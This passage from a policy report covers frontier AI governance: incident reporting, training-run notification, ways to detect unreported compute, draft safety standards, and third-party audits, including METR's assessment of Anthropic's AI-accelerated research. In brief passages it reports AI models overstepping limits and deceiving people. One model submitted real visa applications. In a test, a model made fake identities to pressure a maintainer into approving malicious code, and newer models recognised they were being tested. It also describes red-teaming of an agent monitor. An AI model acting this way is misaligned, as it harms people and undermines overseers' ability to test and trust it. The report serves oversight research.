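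Reports could still be leaked or hacked from inside the government, and the risk grows with the number of recipients. The FRONTIER Act limits access within the department to people who need the information, but it also lets any state attorney general opt in to receive incident reports and the summaries of internal risks. If all fifty did, each report would be held in fifty-one offices and would be only as secure as the least secure of them. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests that states could share confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. Letting officials consult the reports on one well-protected system would be safer than sending a copy to every state.

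Some information will probably leak eventually, so it is sensible for governments to collect little. A stolen description of a company's training methods could help a competitor or a hostile state catch up, while the theft of a list of dates and FLOP totals would only embarrass the company.

### Weak legal authority

Executive Order 14110 relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the president gather information about the industries that defence depends on. Critics doubted that the act let the government require regular reports from companies that sell mostly to ordinary businesses. No court settled the question before President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

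The Trump administration has the same difficulty. Just Security notes that the June 2026 order cites no statute that would support mandatory licensing, and expects courts would quickly block an attempt to impose it. Since October, the White House has nonetheless told developers they must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. This demand followed Anthropic's disclosure that a model it was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to a real State Department website. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that a White House task force has put a Pentagon official in charge of designing the process. Companies will probably cooperate, but it is unclear what law they would break by refusing.

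Congress could remove most of the doubt by passing a statute. A duty to report a date and a number would also be much easier to defend in court than a licensing requirement, because a developer that only has to file a notice can still train and publish what it likes. If American judges treat a model's software or output as protected speech, a licensing law would need clear criteria, prompt decisions and access to the courts.

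### A notice that nobody acts on

The best-supported objection is that governments will collect notices and do nothing with them. The Hugging Face break-in was among the most serious AI incidents made public in 2026, yet California officials said it fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. The EU did receive a report, but GovAI notes that the Act requires no independent investigation. LaRoche (2026) argues in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that the state laws have the same gap. They require developers to report incidents but don't specify what investigation should follow or what evidence the company must keep.

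Defenders of the state laws say the laws are meant to produce information. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about risks that can improve later policy. AEI calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. Both positions are reasonable for 2026, but evidence helps only if somebody examines it, and *Trust but Verify* says California has to make sure enough information about serious incidents reaches the government.

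The law could put duties on the agency as well as the developer when a training run is notified. The agency might have to acknowledge each notice within a week, check that the stated chips could do the stated computation in the stated time, and record whether it plans to ask questions or request a test. The computation check takes minutes. In the example, the first stage needs about 56 days, so a notice that listed 20 would be wrong or incomplete. The FRONTIER Act takes a small step in this direction by requiring the Under Secretary to review every report a developer submits.

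### Licensing under a voluntary label

Some critics fear that notification will turn into licensing once officials get used to advance warning. They can point to events in the United States since June as a good example, though those events began with a voluntary scheme rather than a duty to notify.

The June order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence or preclearance. Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to force two Anthropic models off the market. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, and said the government had asked it to do so. By 8 July the administration had approved its general launch. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the scheme is voluntary in name only, because every developer has seen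 what happened to Anthropic.

This seems right, because no law required OpenAI to wait, but it waited for approval before launching, as it would under a licence. The scheme also lacks the protections that a licensing law would normally have. The NSA's test for covered models is classified, and the administration reportedly completed the rest of the framework in early August without publishing it. According to *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026), the campaign group Protect Democracy is suing for information about it. Adam Conner, who wrote the Center for American Progress article, wrote in Lawfare in October that it is still unclear which models the framework covers, who has access to it and whether it stops developers from sharing models with other governments (*The Many Open Questions*, 2026). Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for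 China* (2026) reports that the framework leaves open models alone.

Conner accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and he asks Congress for a temporary power to hold back a model, subject to disclosure and judicial review. The emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act are close to this. They would also be the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk, though an administration could still try to use export controls and give a different reason.

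A notification law can protect developers from the same drift by stating what happens when the government does not respond. A developer that files 30 days before a run and hears nothing should be free to start on the planned date. An official who wants to stop the run should have to use a separate power and give written reasons.

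## Finding training runs that were not reported

Under a notification law, the government hears only from developers that obey it. Officials need other evidence to find the rest, and there is usually plenty, because anyone who trains a large model has to buy or rent thousands of chips, power and cool them, and employ people who know what the chips are for.

Unreported training runs are easiest to find when the developer is a company in the authority's own country, since officials can question its suppliers, landlord and electricity company. Much of the research deals with a harder case. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) ask how the United States and China could verify each other's compliance with an agreement if either might spend billions of dollars to break it. Methods that fail against a determined state may still work well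 against a company that neglected to report a run.

| Source of evidence | What it can reveal | Who must cooperate | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud records | How much compute each customer rented | Cloud companies | Records exist; regular reports to government are proposed |
| Chip sales | Who bought how many chips | Chip makers, server builders, resellers | Outside estimates exist; a register of individual chips is proposed |
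| Location signals | Roughly where an installed chip is | Chip makers and owners | Prototype exists; a legal requirement is proposed |
| Satellite images | Large data centres and their approximate power | Nobody | In use |
| Electricity records | Large, steady loads | Utilities | Records exist; searching them for AI sites is proposed |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | What a site is for | People who work there or supply it | Common in other fields; international AI programmes are proposed |
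| Inspection | Which chips are present and, with enough access, what they are doing | The site's owner and often its government | In use for export controls; proposed for training runs |

### Cloud bills and chip sales

OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the chips they use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, so a few cloud companies hold records of their largest training runs. Google and Meta probably own most of the chips they train on, and officials could not ask an outside cloud provider about runs on those chips. However, Meta also rents computing from Google and CoreWeave.

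Avellar and Grunewald (2026) suggest in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that cloud companies calculate each large customer's total FLOP from bills and usage logs and report it twice a year. If each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, a run of 10^25 FLOP takes about seven million chip-hours, which would be easy to notice on any bill. Officials would still have to ask what the customer had used the chips for. Cloud companies would also need to pool their records, because each sees only its own share of a customer's computing. Reports could also arrive long after a one-month run had ended.

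American export rules did not directly regulate cloud access as of July 2026. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill before Congress, would let the Commerce Department regulate it.

To find unreported training runs by companies that own their hardware, officials can start with chip sales. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced logic chips and that only three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need. A few governments could therefore have every new AI chip registered at the factory and require owners to report each resale. Avellar and Grunewald propose such a register for the United States.

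Without one, the best public figures are Epoch AI's estimates. Koopmanschap and Barten use them to put the world's stock at 20.2 million frontier AI chips, of which Epoch AI attributes 15.7 million to specific owners. Epoch AI worked from sales revenue, analysts' reports and company statements, so it can estimate how many chips Microsoft owns but not where any particular chip is.

Chinese customers, whom Epoch AI counts as a group, own about 1.1 million of the other 4.5 million, and smaller or unknown owners have 3.4 million. Koopmanschap and Barten think that further work could trace most of these and leave roughly a million unaccounted for.

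Smuggling makes unreported training runs harder to find. Epoch AI estimates that between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached mainland China in 2024 and 2025 in breach of American export controls. (An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip.) By its central estimate, Chinese customers have officially bought 400,000 H100-equivalents of Nvidia computing power since 2022. C4ADS (2026), a research group that studies illicit networks, reported in September that the smuggling has continued.

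### Locating chips and data centres

Timing an AI chip's replies to a server can help to prove where the chip is. Advanced chips contain a secret key that identifies them. A server at a known place sends a message, the chip signs a reply with its key, and the server measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes two milliseconds, the chip is at most 200 kilometres from the server. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chip software would cost less than $1 million and the servers $2.5–12.5 million a year. The method works only once the chip is installed and connected to a network.

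*Tracking AI Chips* (2026), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judges this the best method to combine with physical inspections. It says the method will probably produce useful leads, but that its shortcomings have received too little attention. Scher and Thiergart doubt that the keys in existing chips are safe from a capable state.

The Chip Security Act would require some way of checking the location of exported AI chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in March 2026, and in mid-November Congress was considering adding it to the annual defence bill. The Semiconductor Industry Association called its requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia is a member, but its representatives privately told Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker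 Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing from them in writing.

Analysts can look for AI data centres in satellite images without anyone's cooperation. Epoch AI looks for cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, which together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory. It then uses building permits and company statements to work out who owns the site and how much power it will draw. Counting the fans on the cooling units gives another estimate of the power, and so of the number of chips.

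Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had identified facilities holding 15% of the world's frontier chips. That figure is a poor guide to what a thorough search could find, because Epoch AI was looking only for large sites. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gave about the same share in November 2025 for 13 sites, all in the United States. By September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers* covered 86 sites and an estimated 44% of global AI compute. The estimate on 3 December was 46%, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. A small research group working mainly from public sources has roughly tripled its coverage in a year, and a government with access to tax, customs and utility records should be able to do better.

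Electricity records are of limited use for finding data centres, because smelters, paper mills and the 137 cryptocurrency mines that the US government has identified also draw a lot of power day and night. The records are most useful when officials already have a list of suspicious buildings.

### People and inspections

People who work at a data centre can reveal whether it is training a model or answering customers' questions, which satellite images can't show. Scher and colleagues propose interviewing researchers, data-centre operators, cooling technicians and hardware suppliers to find undeclared sites or errors in what a country has reported. Whistleblower programmes are simple and could start soon, but Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, consider their effectiveness unclear because it depends on how many people know about a violation and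 how loyal they are.

Inspectors can visit a data centre, count the chips and compare a sample of serial numbers with official records. American export officials already do this abroad. These inspections take a lot of staff, so Avellar and Grunewald would reserve them for the riskiest cases. They also suggest a check that needs fewer staff, in which officials pick a chip at random and give its owner 24 to 48 hours to send it to a nearby American embassy.

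An inspector has to know which building to visit. In the 1980s the International Atomic Energy Agency concentrated on the facilities that countries had declared, which contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme. The agency now considers a wide range of information about a country as a whole. Inspectors of AI data centres also need the other sources to know where to look.

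It also matters whether inspections are unannounced. Rehman (2026) notes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the March version of the bill made inspections only one option among several and called them "periodic", which does not require them to be unannounced.

### Why hidden sites are the weak point

In July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements and divided enforcement into three problems: preventing violations at monitored data centres, keeping new chips out of unmonitored sites, and finding capacity that is already hidden. They concluded that finding hidden capacity is the first of these to fail as the threshold falls. The eight proposals focus more on monitored data centres.

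A lower threshold brings in smaller sites, which are harder to recognise and far more numerous. The paper cites estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Smaller sites also employ fewer people who might reveal an unreported run. Officials can still track new chips from the factory whatever the threshold, and secret factories for frontier chips are infeasible today.

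The ranking is convincing, but it makes the other two problems look closer to being solved than they are. Koopmanschap and Barten assume that governments have built a full system for tracking and monitoring chips, which nobody has done. They also consider only technical feasibility, not commercial and political resistance.

They estimate that satellites can reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. A data centre of that size needs large cooling equipment that looks odd on a small building. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket, and a site with 100 fits in a 12-metre container.

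The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single small study, in which an image classifier recognised every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. Recognising a data centre in a picture is easier than searching a whole country for one, and Epoch AI says its catalogue often misses sites below 100 megawatts. Intelligence agencies may do better than either the classifier or Epoch AI. Deliberate concealment makes every method less reliable, and Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

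### What a small site can train

How much this matters depends on the threshold. If 10,000 chips each sustain 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, together they perform 4 × 10^18. A run of 10^26 FLOP then takes

10^26 / (4 × 10^18) = 25 million seconds, or about 290 days

The same calculation for smaller sites and lower thresholds gives:

| Site | 10^26 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
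| 10,000 chips, about 10 megawatts | 290 days | 29 days | 3 days | 42 minutes |
| 1,000 chips, about 1 megawatt | 8 years | 290 days | 29 days | 7 hours |
| 100 chips, about 0.1 megawatts | 79 years | 8 years | 290 days | 3 days |

Satellites are a useful check on training runs of 10^26 FLOP. A site below 10 megawatts, too small for satellites to find reliably, would need more than nine months for such a run, and few developers would wait that long when a larger site could finish in weeks. At the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, a 10-megawatt site would need only a month, so officials would have to rely much more on cloud and sales records.

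Satellites can't detect training runs at the lower treaty thresholds, because these runs need so few chips. MIRI's draft treaty sets its ban on training at 10^24 FLOP, which a site with 1,000 chips, about one in 20,000 of the world's stock, could pass in a month. The draft requires approval and monitoring starting at 10^22 FLOP, which 100 chips could reach in three days.

A treaty with these thresholds has to control the chips themselves. MIRI's draft would do this by moving AI chips into monitored facilities if they are in clusters with more computing power than 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so the cluster limit fits the training ban well. The hard part is moving the chips, because governments would have to find and collect millions that companies have already bought.

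The problem gets harder over time. If a threshold of 10^25 FLOP fell sixfold each year to keep up with better training methods, it would be about 2.8 × 10^23 FLOP after two years, which a 10-megawatt site could perform in under a day. Governments would then have to choose between a threshold that covers dangerous models and one that satellites can help to enforce.

I would expect that choice to be much less painful for a notification law than for a ban.

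Under a notification rule, the government still hears from the large companies if a small developer fails to file. But if a treaty bans training above 10^24 FLOP because a single run could be catastrophic, one missed site may defeat its purpose.

### Checking a declared run without seeing the model

After officials find a data centre, they still need to know what its chips are doing. The owner might declare a run of 8 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the EU's threshold, and an inspector could check this by reading the code and copying the model. Few developers would agree to that, since a leak could expose their most valuable secrets.

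Scher and Thiergart and Baker and colleagues both describe a way to check the declaration by repeating parts of the work. In outline, it goes like this:

1. The developer keeps a log of what its chips do and saves copies of the model at intervals during training.
2. The inspector selects a few stretches of the log.
3. A separate computing cluster, which both sides trust not to leak, starts from a saved copy and repeats the training for that stretch.
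4. The cluster reports only whether the result matches the next saved copy.
5. The inspector adds up the chip-hours that the log explains and compares them with the total available at the site.

The last step is to check whether the chips had enough unaccounted-for time for an undeclared run. In a year, 10,000 chips at the speed used above can perform about 1.26 × 10^26 FLOP. The log must account for about 92% of that to rule out a hidden run of 10^25 FLOP, and more than 99% to rule out one of 10^24 FLOP. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the monitoring of known chips to remain fairly effective as thresholds fall, but this accounting gets harder.

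Repeating a run exactly is also difficult. Chips that work in parallel may add numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding. *OVIG* (2026), a paper on checking outsourced training, finds that exact repetition is hard in training systems built for speed. A cryptographic proof could instead show that the run happened as declared, but such proofs still require too much computation for routine use on large models.

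Baker and colleagues describe other technical checks. Chips could record their own activity securely, devices on the network cables could examine the data passing between chips, or sensors could check whether power use matches the declared work. Inspectors could add some versions of the cable devices and sensors to existing data centres.

Scher and Thiergart also favour limiting the connections between chips. For example, 128 chips might have fast links to each other but only a slow link to everything else. The group could still answer users' questions in text, but it couldn't efficiently join a large training run. Inspectors could confirm these limits from the cables and cameras without seeing any code.

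Most of the technology for detecting unreported training runs isn't ready. Baker and colleagues think states could probably get around the technical checks until researchers make substantial progress. They think whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence work, by contrast, need relatively little preparation. Scher and Thiergart estimated that a tamper-proof monitoring device that sits beside existing chips would take one to two years to develop and about another year to produce and install. They expected most of the other methods to also need years of research.

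They also stress that physical access can often make up for missing technology. This helps a national regulator more than it helps rival states, because a regulator can send its own staff into a company's data centre under a legal duty of confidentiality, whereas the United States and China would first have to agree on a computer that both trust.

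## Writing a safety standard and auditing companies against it

Officials who learn of a training run still have to find out whether the resulting model is acceptable. The red lines are too vague to test a model against, so someone first has to turn them into requirements that two honest testers would apply in the same way.

### From a red line to a requirement

Take the line against AI that substantially increases anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction. Part of a standard for it might look like this (the details and numbers are invented):

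| Step | Draft requirement |
|---|---|
| Threat scenario | One person with a biology degree, $50,000 and six months tries to produce a known pathogen |
| Test | Volunteers with that background plan the work. Half have the internet but no AI model, and half also have the new model with its safeguards off. Experts score the plans without knowing who had the model |
| Pass level | The 95% confidence interval for the increase in workable plans stays below 10 percentage points |
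| Safeguards if the model fails | Filters on requests and answers, closure of suspicious accounts, tighter protection of the parameters |
| Evidence to keep | The exact model version, instructions to volunteers, every transcript and score, and the filter logs, for five years |

The scenario specifies who "anyone" is, which matters because a model may help a novice a great deal and an experienced virologist hardly at all, or the other way round. A full standard would therefore need several scenarios, including chemical and nuclear ones, each with its own test.

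A few hundred exam questions would be a cheaper test, but the draft uses volunteers because a model can answer correctly and still be a poor guide for someone attempting the work. Anthropic ran a small trial of this kind before it released Claude Opus 4. Participants who had the model scored about two and a half times as high as those who had only the internet, and Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to the model partly because of this result. The volunteers in the draft use the model with its safeguards off because safeguards can fail and anyone can remove them from an open-weight model.

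Much of the argument would be about the pass level. Suppose each group has 100 volunteers, and 10 people in the internet-only group produce a workable plan, against 14 in the group with the model. The increase is 4 percentage points, and its 95% confidence interval is

4 ± 1.96 × 100 × √(0.10 × 0.90 / 100 + 0.14 × 0.86 / 100), or about −5 to 13 points

Under the draft, the model fails because the true increase could be as large as 13 points, even though the difference is not statistically significant. With 400 volunteers in each group and the same success rates, the interval would shrink to about −0.5 to 8.5 points and the model would pass. The draft puts the burden of proof on developers, as the Beijing signatories wanted, and gives them a reason to pay for large trials. A rule that required only "no significant difference" would shift that burden away from developers and reward small, sloppy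 trials, because these rarely find a significant difference.

The choice of comparison group also matters. If that group could use any AI already on sale, five successive models could each add 4 points and all pass, even though the last would be 20 points above the starting level.

A developer could still release a model that fails the trial if it can keep the dangerous help from reaching users. "Effective filters" is no easier to check than "substantial help", so the standard needs numbers here as well. Suppose a filter stops 99% of dangerous requests. Someone who tries 100 different wordings would get at least one past it with a probability of

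1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

if each attempt is independent of the others. If the developer closes an account at the third blocked request, the probability falls to 1 − 0.99^3, or about 3% per account. An auditor should therefore test the filter and the account rule together, and find out how easily a banned user can open another account.

The records allow an auditor to repeat part of the work on the same version of the model, but the company may soon replace that version. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of leading developers, warns that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as the company changes the model or the software around it. It proposes that each finding list its assumptions and lapse when one of them no longer holds.

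### What auditors would examine

The draft above covers a model and its filters, but Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, since a model can cause harm without reaching a customer. The amount of harm depends partly on who can get hold of the model and who decides how to use it.

Auditors need a version of the model with its safeguards off, early enough for the results to affect the decision to release it. They also benefit from seeing its raw chain of thought, the text a reasoning model writes while it works on a problem. Companies have shown that they can provide this kind of access. According to the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, in a pilot.

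Auditing information security requires a different kind of access. The auditors need to know who can copy the model's parameters and who has done so, and they need permission to attempt a break-in. Their findings would be valuable to a thief, so the audit itself has to be secure. METR (2026) lists six levels of confidentiality among its own precautions. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only a few members of the audit team, on the company's premises.

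To assess a company's governance, auditors need minutes of safety decisions, incident records and interviews with staff, preferably without their managers present. They might ask how much of the company's computing goes to safety research, who can stop a release, and whether that person has ever done so, since a company can have an impressive safety committee that never refuses anything. None of this takes much technical skill, but it depends on candid answers.

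Because access varies so much, Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lowest level, which they considered the best current practice in January 2026, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly report on a particular system. They recommend that the companies closest to the frontier move soon to the next level, where auditors see more confidential information and examine the company more broadly. At the highest level, auditors could rule out any company deception that would affect their findings. The top two levels are not yet feasible.

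### Who should do the auditing

A government institute is the natural choice for weapons-related tests because it can use secret intelligence about how weapons programmes succeed or fail, and it does not depend on developers for income. However, it has to compete with the companies for a small group of specialists, usually while offering lower salaries, and a government that wants its country's companies to win may not want a strict auditor. Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors partly because they doubt that governments alone would have enough expertise and capacity, or could keep up with the technology.

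A private firm that the developer hires could expand more quickly, since every new customer pays for more staff. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, by the Transparency Coalition, a group that campaigns for AI legislation, compares such firms to the accountants who check company finances. Accountants stake their reputations on their work, and Arthur Andersen collapsed after approving Enron's accounts.

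The example is less reassuring than the group intends. Andersen approved the accounts even though its reputation was at stake, and it was punished only after investors had lost their money, whereas a red line is supposed to prevent the disaster. Brundage and colleagues suggest several precautions, including disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts that stop a developer from shopping around for a lenient auditor, and a waiting period for staff who move between auditors and developers. They also call for urgent work on alternatives to having the audited company pay the auditor.

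Alternatively, a regulator could keep a list of accredited firms, assign one to each developer and recover the cost through a fee. The auditor would then have much less reason to please the developer, because the developer could not replace it. The auditors would also need oversight, for which Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit body modelled on the board that oversees American accounting firms. This body could withdraw a firm's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards.

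Having the regulator assign auditors works badly when only a handful of firms are qualified, because the regulator has little choice and most of the candidates may already have worked for the developer. Once enough qualified firms exist, it is the best arrangement for routine company audits. A government institute should keep control of weapons tests, though, even if private firms do some of the work.

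### What laws and standards require now

No government yet combines a precise safety standard with a compulsory independent audit of frontier developers.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest on testing. Companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the AI Act. For models in the Act's strictest class, signatories must define levels of risk, decide which levels are acceptable and explain why. They must also have independent outside evaluators test the model, unless it is no riskier than one already assessed or the developer cannot find a qualified evaluator. Each developer chooses its evaluator and sets its own limits, so limits on weapons-related risk could differ between signatories.

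Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act requires an independent audit. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they use outside parties to assess catastrophic risk and, when they release a model, to disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used no outside evaluators could apparently comply by saying so. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al.) concludes that California will need to strengthen its system for evaluating models.

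Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which requires annual independent audits of major frontier developers from 2028 and includes rules on the auditors' access and on keeping and publishing the results. But each developer writes its own safety framework, so an audit may establish only that the company followed its own rules. A developer whose framework allows a 30-point increase in workable weapons plans could pass an Illinois audit but fail the draft standard above.

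Governor Newsom signed two more California laws on AI audits in September 2026. SB 813 creates a framework for organisations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of auditors and sets standards for their independence, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). Transparency Coalition adds that nobody may offer or carry out an AI audit in the state without registering. On these descriptions, the laws mainly regulate auditors and do not clearly require a developer to hire one, although the CBS News headline *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* suggests a broader duty.

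California's proposed Assure Act would put outside auditors inside the largest AI developers and extend the state's rules to more companies and more of the development process (Washenko 2026, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*). Virginia is at an earlier stage. HB 797 requires a legislative commission to recommend how the state should license auditors, and legislators may consider a bill in early 2027.

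International standards give auditors a method for assessing companies but do not set the level of safety a model must reach to pass. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, covers how an organisation manages AI, including its policies, division of responsibilities and risk assessments. Certification firms already audit companies against it. It sets no limit on what a model may be able to do, so a certified company could build a model that crosses every red line. The risk management framework from America's National Institute of Standards and Technology, also from 2023, is voluntary and sets no such limit either.

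### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed recent outside assessment was not required by any law. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The assessment is relevant to the red line against AI that improves itself without human agreement and help, because a company moves towards that line as its models do more of its research.

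METR's assessment of Anthropic took about two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic supplied data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and its staff's use of AI. In a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR called the access unprecedented and said it included forecasts for a future model. But METR worked from records and interviews and neither asked for nor received the unreleased models themselves, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

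Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is a composite of benchmark scores, which rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analysis choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it.

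#### A threshold of two

The estimate matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated" progress. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the threshold as a doubling of the fastest sustained rate of progress seen before AI contributed much to research. The threshold is met if the company observes or expects the doubling and AI is a plausible cause.

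In August, Anthropic reported publicly that AI had made its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The confidential version of the report put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. Brinsa reports that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks it has been crossed. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models rather than its observations of current ones.

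The parties could disagree honestly, because the benchmark interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes two and the policy allows either observation or expectation to count. A standard for outside auditors would have to name the measure and say which end of the interval decides the result. If the developer had to show that acceleration was below two, as in the draft weapons standard, Anthropic would have failed on the benchmark evidence, because the upper end is 2.8.

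#### What the public could not see

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could say that information had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that information. Its published table of what it saw but could not discuss lists estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

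Anthropic withheld the information because it could help other developers go faster. This is a serious reason not to publish it, since releasing the best available guide to speeding up AI research could increase the danger from that research. But it does not justify keeping the evidence from a regulator. Brundage and colleagues propose publishing a redacted report and sending the full one to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the full version.

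Partway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable, before METR had reached a conclusion on it. An auditor with a legal right of access could have insisted on finishing the check.

METR takes no payment for its risk assessments but accepts free use of the companies' models, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. It still depends on the companies in other ways. Bot Mutiny notes METR's admission that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. It also reports that Anthropic had offered a job to one member of the team, who declined it, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR was open about all of this, but an auditor should not have to rely on the goodwill of the company it is auditing.

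The staffing figures give an idea of what compulsory audits would take. METR spent about 27 person-weeks on one question at one company. In mid-2025, 12 developers had models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP. Ten questions a year at each of them, at the same effort, would take

27.5 × 10 × 12 = 3,300 person-weeks

or about 70 people working full-time. The salaries would be a small expense for the industry, but there may not yet be 70 suitable people who don't already work for a developer.

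### Whether anyone can certify that a model is safe

A critic could object that no auditor knows how to certify a frontier model as safe. The British government took a similar view when it launched its AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) in November 2023, writing in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* that the institute's evaluations were not meant to designate any particular system as safe.

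It is much easier to show that a model has a dangerous ability than to show that it lacks one. A better prompt, a new software tool or a little fine-tuning may reveal an ability that the testers missed. Rare failures are also hard to rule out. If a model behaves well in 1,000 independent trials, the testers can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 0.3%. A model that people use a million times a day could still fail up to about 3,000 times a day.

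Even that calculation assumes that the model behaves in a test as it would in normal use, which recent evidence makes doubtful. In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities to pressure the maintainer of a real software project into approving malicious code. The institute replayed the scenario with newer Claude models and published the results in October as *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. The newer models attacked less often but said more often that they were being tested. The attack rate alone cannot show whether the models had improved or had learned to recognise a test and behave well in it. This is a particular problem for the red line on deception, because a model that could fool its regulators might also pass their tests.

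So the objection is correct about certifying that a model is safe, but much weaker against certifying that the developer did the required tests, has working safeguards and made a sound argument for release.

Auditors can test a safeguard by attacking it, whatever the model's abilities. In 2026 METR and Redwood Research, another safety research organisation, spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents. They found vulnerabilities in the version that OpenAI had used up to 21 July. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected the system in use, though METR has not verified this. They found these specific faults without having to decide whether the agents were dangerous. An audit law could require a second visit to check the repairs.

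An auditor can also reject a safety argument without proving that the model is dangerous. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted report by Anthropic on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and judged that it generally presented its evidence clearly. In May, METR (2026) was more critical of the company's February report on automated research, finding that it did not adequately support its conclusion. That report relied partly on a survey of how staff used the model, which METR considered weak evidence because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. METR also thought the argument missed the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it completely, a gap it found mainly by examining the report's reasoning. By October, METR estimated that this substantial speedup was happening.

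Even under such an audit, a company could follow every procedure and still build a dangerous model, and Brundage and colleagues fear that auditing could become a box-ticking exercise. An auditor who relies on company records can also miss whatever the company leaves out. METR noted that the February report depended heavily on non-public evidence, and that METR had seen only some of this evidence, through other work. A certificate should therefore state its level of assurance, the model version it covers and its expiry date.

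The standard should also specify what happens when the tests are inconclusive. The safest rule is to treat the model as if it had the dangerous ability and require the corresponding safeguards. Anthropic did this voluntarily with Claude Opus 4. The rule makes some harmless models more expensive to release, but it also gives developers a reason to improve their tests. The rule is harder to apply to open-weight models because users can remove the safeguards. A developer with inconclusive results would therefore have to keep the weights private until it had better evidence.

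## Auditing countries through an international body

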